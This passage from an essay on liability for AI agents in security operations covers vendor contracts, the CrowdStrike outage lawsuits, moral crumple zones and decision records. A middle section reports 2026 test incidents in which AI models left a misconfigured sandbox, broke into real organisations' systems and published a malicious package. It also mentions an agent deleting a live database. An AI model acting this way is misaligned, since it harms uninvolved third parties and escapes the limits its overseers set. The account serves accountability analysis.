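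Suppose the wholesaler's contract has the same terms, the wholesaler pays €60,000 a year for three years, and the theft costs it €2 million. It could recover at most €180,000, or 9% of its loss, and might recover nothing because the loss came from a missed threat. Its contract is with the managed-service firm, whose own contract with the vendor probably limits liability in a similar way.

Under the same terms, the product is not for use in life-support systems or anywhere that a failure could cause death or severe injury, and the customer is responsible for safe use in such places. This could hurt the hospital in a dispute with its vendor. It protects the vendor much less against a patient's claim, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't let a contract limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A court can consider the product's intended use, but a vendor that markets its agent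 to hospitals can't easily argue that it didn't foresee a hospital using it. CrowdStrike's terms also include an acknowledgment that some of their limits may not fully apply in the European Economic Area.

Some vendors offer to cover some of the costs of a breach. CrowdStrike gives customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain breach costs, according to its report for the quarter ending in April 2026. The company has insured itself against these claims and, as of that report, had incurred no material costs from them.

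Contracts also settle who is responsible for automatic actions. The British telecoms company BT sells a managed service based on CrowdStrike's software, and in one package its security staff can automatically quarantine a customer's machine. The customer signs a document listing the machines BT may act on, and BT disclaims responsibility for the impact on them. The customer also has to repair a quarantined machine and tell BT before BT releases it. Under a contract like this, the hospital would probably bear the cost of the mistake, even if the person who signed had no idea what the server did.

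### The lawsuits after the CrowdStrike outage

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, far more than other airlines, and puts its losses at over $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta in return. CRN reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its IT systems were outdated and it refused offers of help.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed a fraud claim by Delta against CrowdStrike but let its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. A vendor whose AI agent acted outside a customer's settings might face a similar claim.

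Gross negligence matters because courts in many places won't enforce a contract's limit on liability when a company has been grossly negligent. But Ellerbe wasn't persuaded by Delta's arguments for recovering more than its contract allows, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* interprets her ruling as a sign that the limit will hold. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any payment to less than $10 million, under 2% of what Delta says it lost. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

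Passengers have had even less success against the vendor, CrowdStrike. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that a federal judge rejected their claims because a law that deregulated US airlines bars them, just as it would bar the same claims against the airlines. He reasoned that such lawsuits would push security vendors to change their services and prices for airlines. An appeals court agreed in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about how broadly the law applies.

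Delta itself has had to answer to its passengers. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let them pursue some previously dismissed claims against the airline in January 2026. The US Department of Transportation also investigated how Delta, as CrowdStrike's customer, treated passengers after the failure. It closed the case after finding that they had received prompt refunds and adequate help, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

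Shareholders tried and failed to hold CrowdStrike's leaders responsible. In January 2026, a judge dismissed their claim of misleading statements, and courts dismissed the remaining suits against directors and officers that spring.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, records about $178 million in expenses from the outage by January 2026, after insurance. But the company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects insurers to cover them in full. Customers can't always rely on their own insurers. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer refused to pay United Airlines, arguing that others had already compensated the airline.

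Under rules and contracts like these, the parties in the two invented cases would owe roughly the following:

| Party | Missed payroll theft | Hospital disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | An explanation of the agent's verdict; little or no money | An explanation; possibly full compensation to the patient |
| Managed-service firm | Prompt notice to the wholesaler; money up to its contract limit if it broke the contract | An account of how it set up the agent; compensation if it was careless |
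| Customer | Reports to the authorities, notice to staff and perhaps compensation | Reports to the authorities; care for the patient and perhaps compensation |
| Analyst | An honest account of what she saw | An honest account of how she responded |
| Security chief | Reasons for accepting a review of under a minute | Reasons for letting the agent disconnect that server |
| Board | Evidence that it approved and oversaw the security measures | The same |

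### The moral crumple zone

The analyst who approved the closure owes very little on this list, yet the decision carries her name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if she had little control over it, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

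One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They misread what was happening and lost control. Elish observed that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had shaped the situation the pilots faced.

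The payroll case has the same structure. The managed-service firm can truthfully say that a trained analyst reviewed and approved the closure. But she had 50 seconds and a summary that gave travel as the likely explanation, and Microsoft's phishing experiment suggests that many analysts would have accepted that explanation. Dismissing her would not change the workload or the agent, so the next analyst would probably make the same mistake.

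It would be just as bad to conclude that nobody is responsible. Ghanem discusses what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. When a system learns its behaviour from data, its designers control less of what it does, so it is less fair to blame them for any one action. Ghanem treats this as a reason to make a named person answer for the system. He argues that people choose more carefully when they know they will have to justify the choice, whereas a model can't be held to a promise. He points out that the vendor's chief executive answered publicly for the coding agent that deleted a live database.

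Elish's warning and Ghanem's reply are compatible if the named person could have prevented the mistake. Ghanem requires this person to have real authority over the system and enough information, competence and time. The night analyst doesn't meet these conditions, but the manager who set the quota of 400 approvals probably does, as does whoever allowed the agent to disconnect the hospital's server.

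But a senior title doesn't guarantee that authority. If a board buys an agent to cut staff costs and the security chief can't refuse or restrict it, naming him as its owner only shifts the blame to someone more senior. One safeguard is to let him record his objections and the board's answer before the agent goes live.

### Blame for the 2026 testing incidents

Break-ins in 2026 show how companies divide blame when an AI agent does the damage. The AI laboratory Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories. Each model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text.

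Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The Record reports that they got into those systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI described a similar incident, in which its model compromised a website that shared a name with the fictional target, and attributed it to "a testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular. Both laboratories had used Irregular, but Anthropic described a shared mistake and OpenAI described a mistake by its contractor.

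Irregular attributed the incidents to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. "Oversight" here seems to mean a mistake rather than supervision, since the company said it had given the models internet access "unintentionally". It also argued that models need internet access for their abilities to be fully tested.

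In a later report by The Record, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses". A professor named Woodward criticised Irregular's statement that it had no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. The statement could be true and still mislead, because Irregular's customers were the laboratories, not the organisations that the models had broken into.

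The internet connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they kept going once inside. In its second account of the incidents, Anthropic examined the models' behaviour and found no single root cause. It reported biased reasoning, which was less common in its newer models, and admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which the model can't solve a deliberately misconfigured exercise without leaving the permitted area.

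That second account is more useful than the first, because fixing the connection alone would have left the models' behaviour unchanged. But it doesn't reduce the companies' responsibility. Retraining repairs a model rather than disciplining it, and a model can't compensate anyone. Either company could also have discovered the connection by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment.

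The three affected organisations hadn't agreed to any of this. PBS reports that two of them hadn't noticed the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Their weak passwords made the break-ins easier, but they learned who was responsible only because Anthropic had kept records of its tests and searched them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that Anthropic's disclosure and one by OpenAI nine days earlier don't establish a pattern across the industry.

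### What a decision record should contain

A SOC needs the same kind of record for each decision its AI tools make. Here is what it could look like for the payroll case:

| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Every search and its result, including empty and failed ones | Other alerts from this address: none. Mailbox settings: no search |
| Version | The model, its instructions and any thresholds | Agent 4.2, instructions of 3 March |
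| Confidence | The score, and whether anyone has compared such scores with outcomes | 93% harmless; no comparison |
| Permission used | The rule that allowed the action, who granted it and when it expires | Close login alerts after approval; security chief, 12 January; expires in six months |
| Reviewer | Who decided, and what the screen showed | Night analyst; saw the verdict and summary, not the logs |
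| Time spent | Time on this case, and how many others were waiting | 50 seconds; 212 waiting |
| Reasons | The agent's and the reviewer's, in separate entries | Agent: business travel. Analyst: none |

The evidence is more important than the agent's stated reasons, which may sound sensible without describing what led to the verdict. Running the agent again won't show that either, because it may search differently and the vendor may have replaced the model. The SOC therefore has to save the agent's search results when it reaches the verdict.

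Nobody, including the agent, should be able to rewrite the record. The shared record in AIDA, the system by Tsegai and colleagues, works this way. A SOC should also keep its record on a system that the agent can't alter, or an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the traces. The customer needs its own copy too, because otherwise the vendor, which has the strongest reason to avoid blame, controls the explanation of what went wrong.

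Storage is a minor obstacle. At 50 kilobytes per decision, a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would produce about 55 gigabytes a year. Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who made the product, but usually no later than ten years after the product reached the market. The records also contain personal data, which the GDPR doesn't let a company keep for longer than it needs. The hospital could reasonably keep records of disconnections for years and delete those of routine closures much sooner.

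A manager could use records of how long analysts spend on each case to punish slow reviewers, who would then approve cases even faster. The records must also show how many cases were waiting, because a fifty-second review that would look careless with an empty queue looks unavoidable if 212 cases were waiting.

A full record can change who should answer for the theft. If it shows that the mail server had stopped sending logs, the wholesaler's IT staff have to explain why nobody noticed. If the agent found the new forwarding rule and classified it as harmless, the vendor has to explain that classification. If the rule was on the analyst's screen but she had less than a minute to read it, the managed-service firm has to explain her workload.
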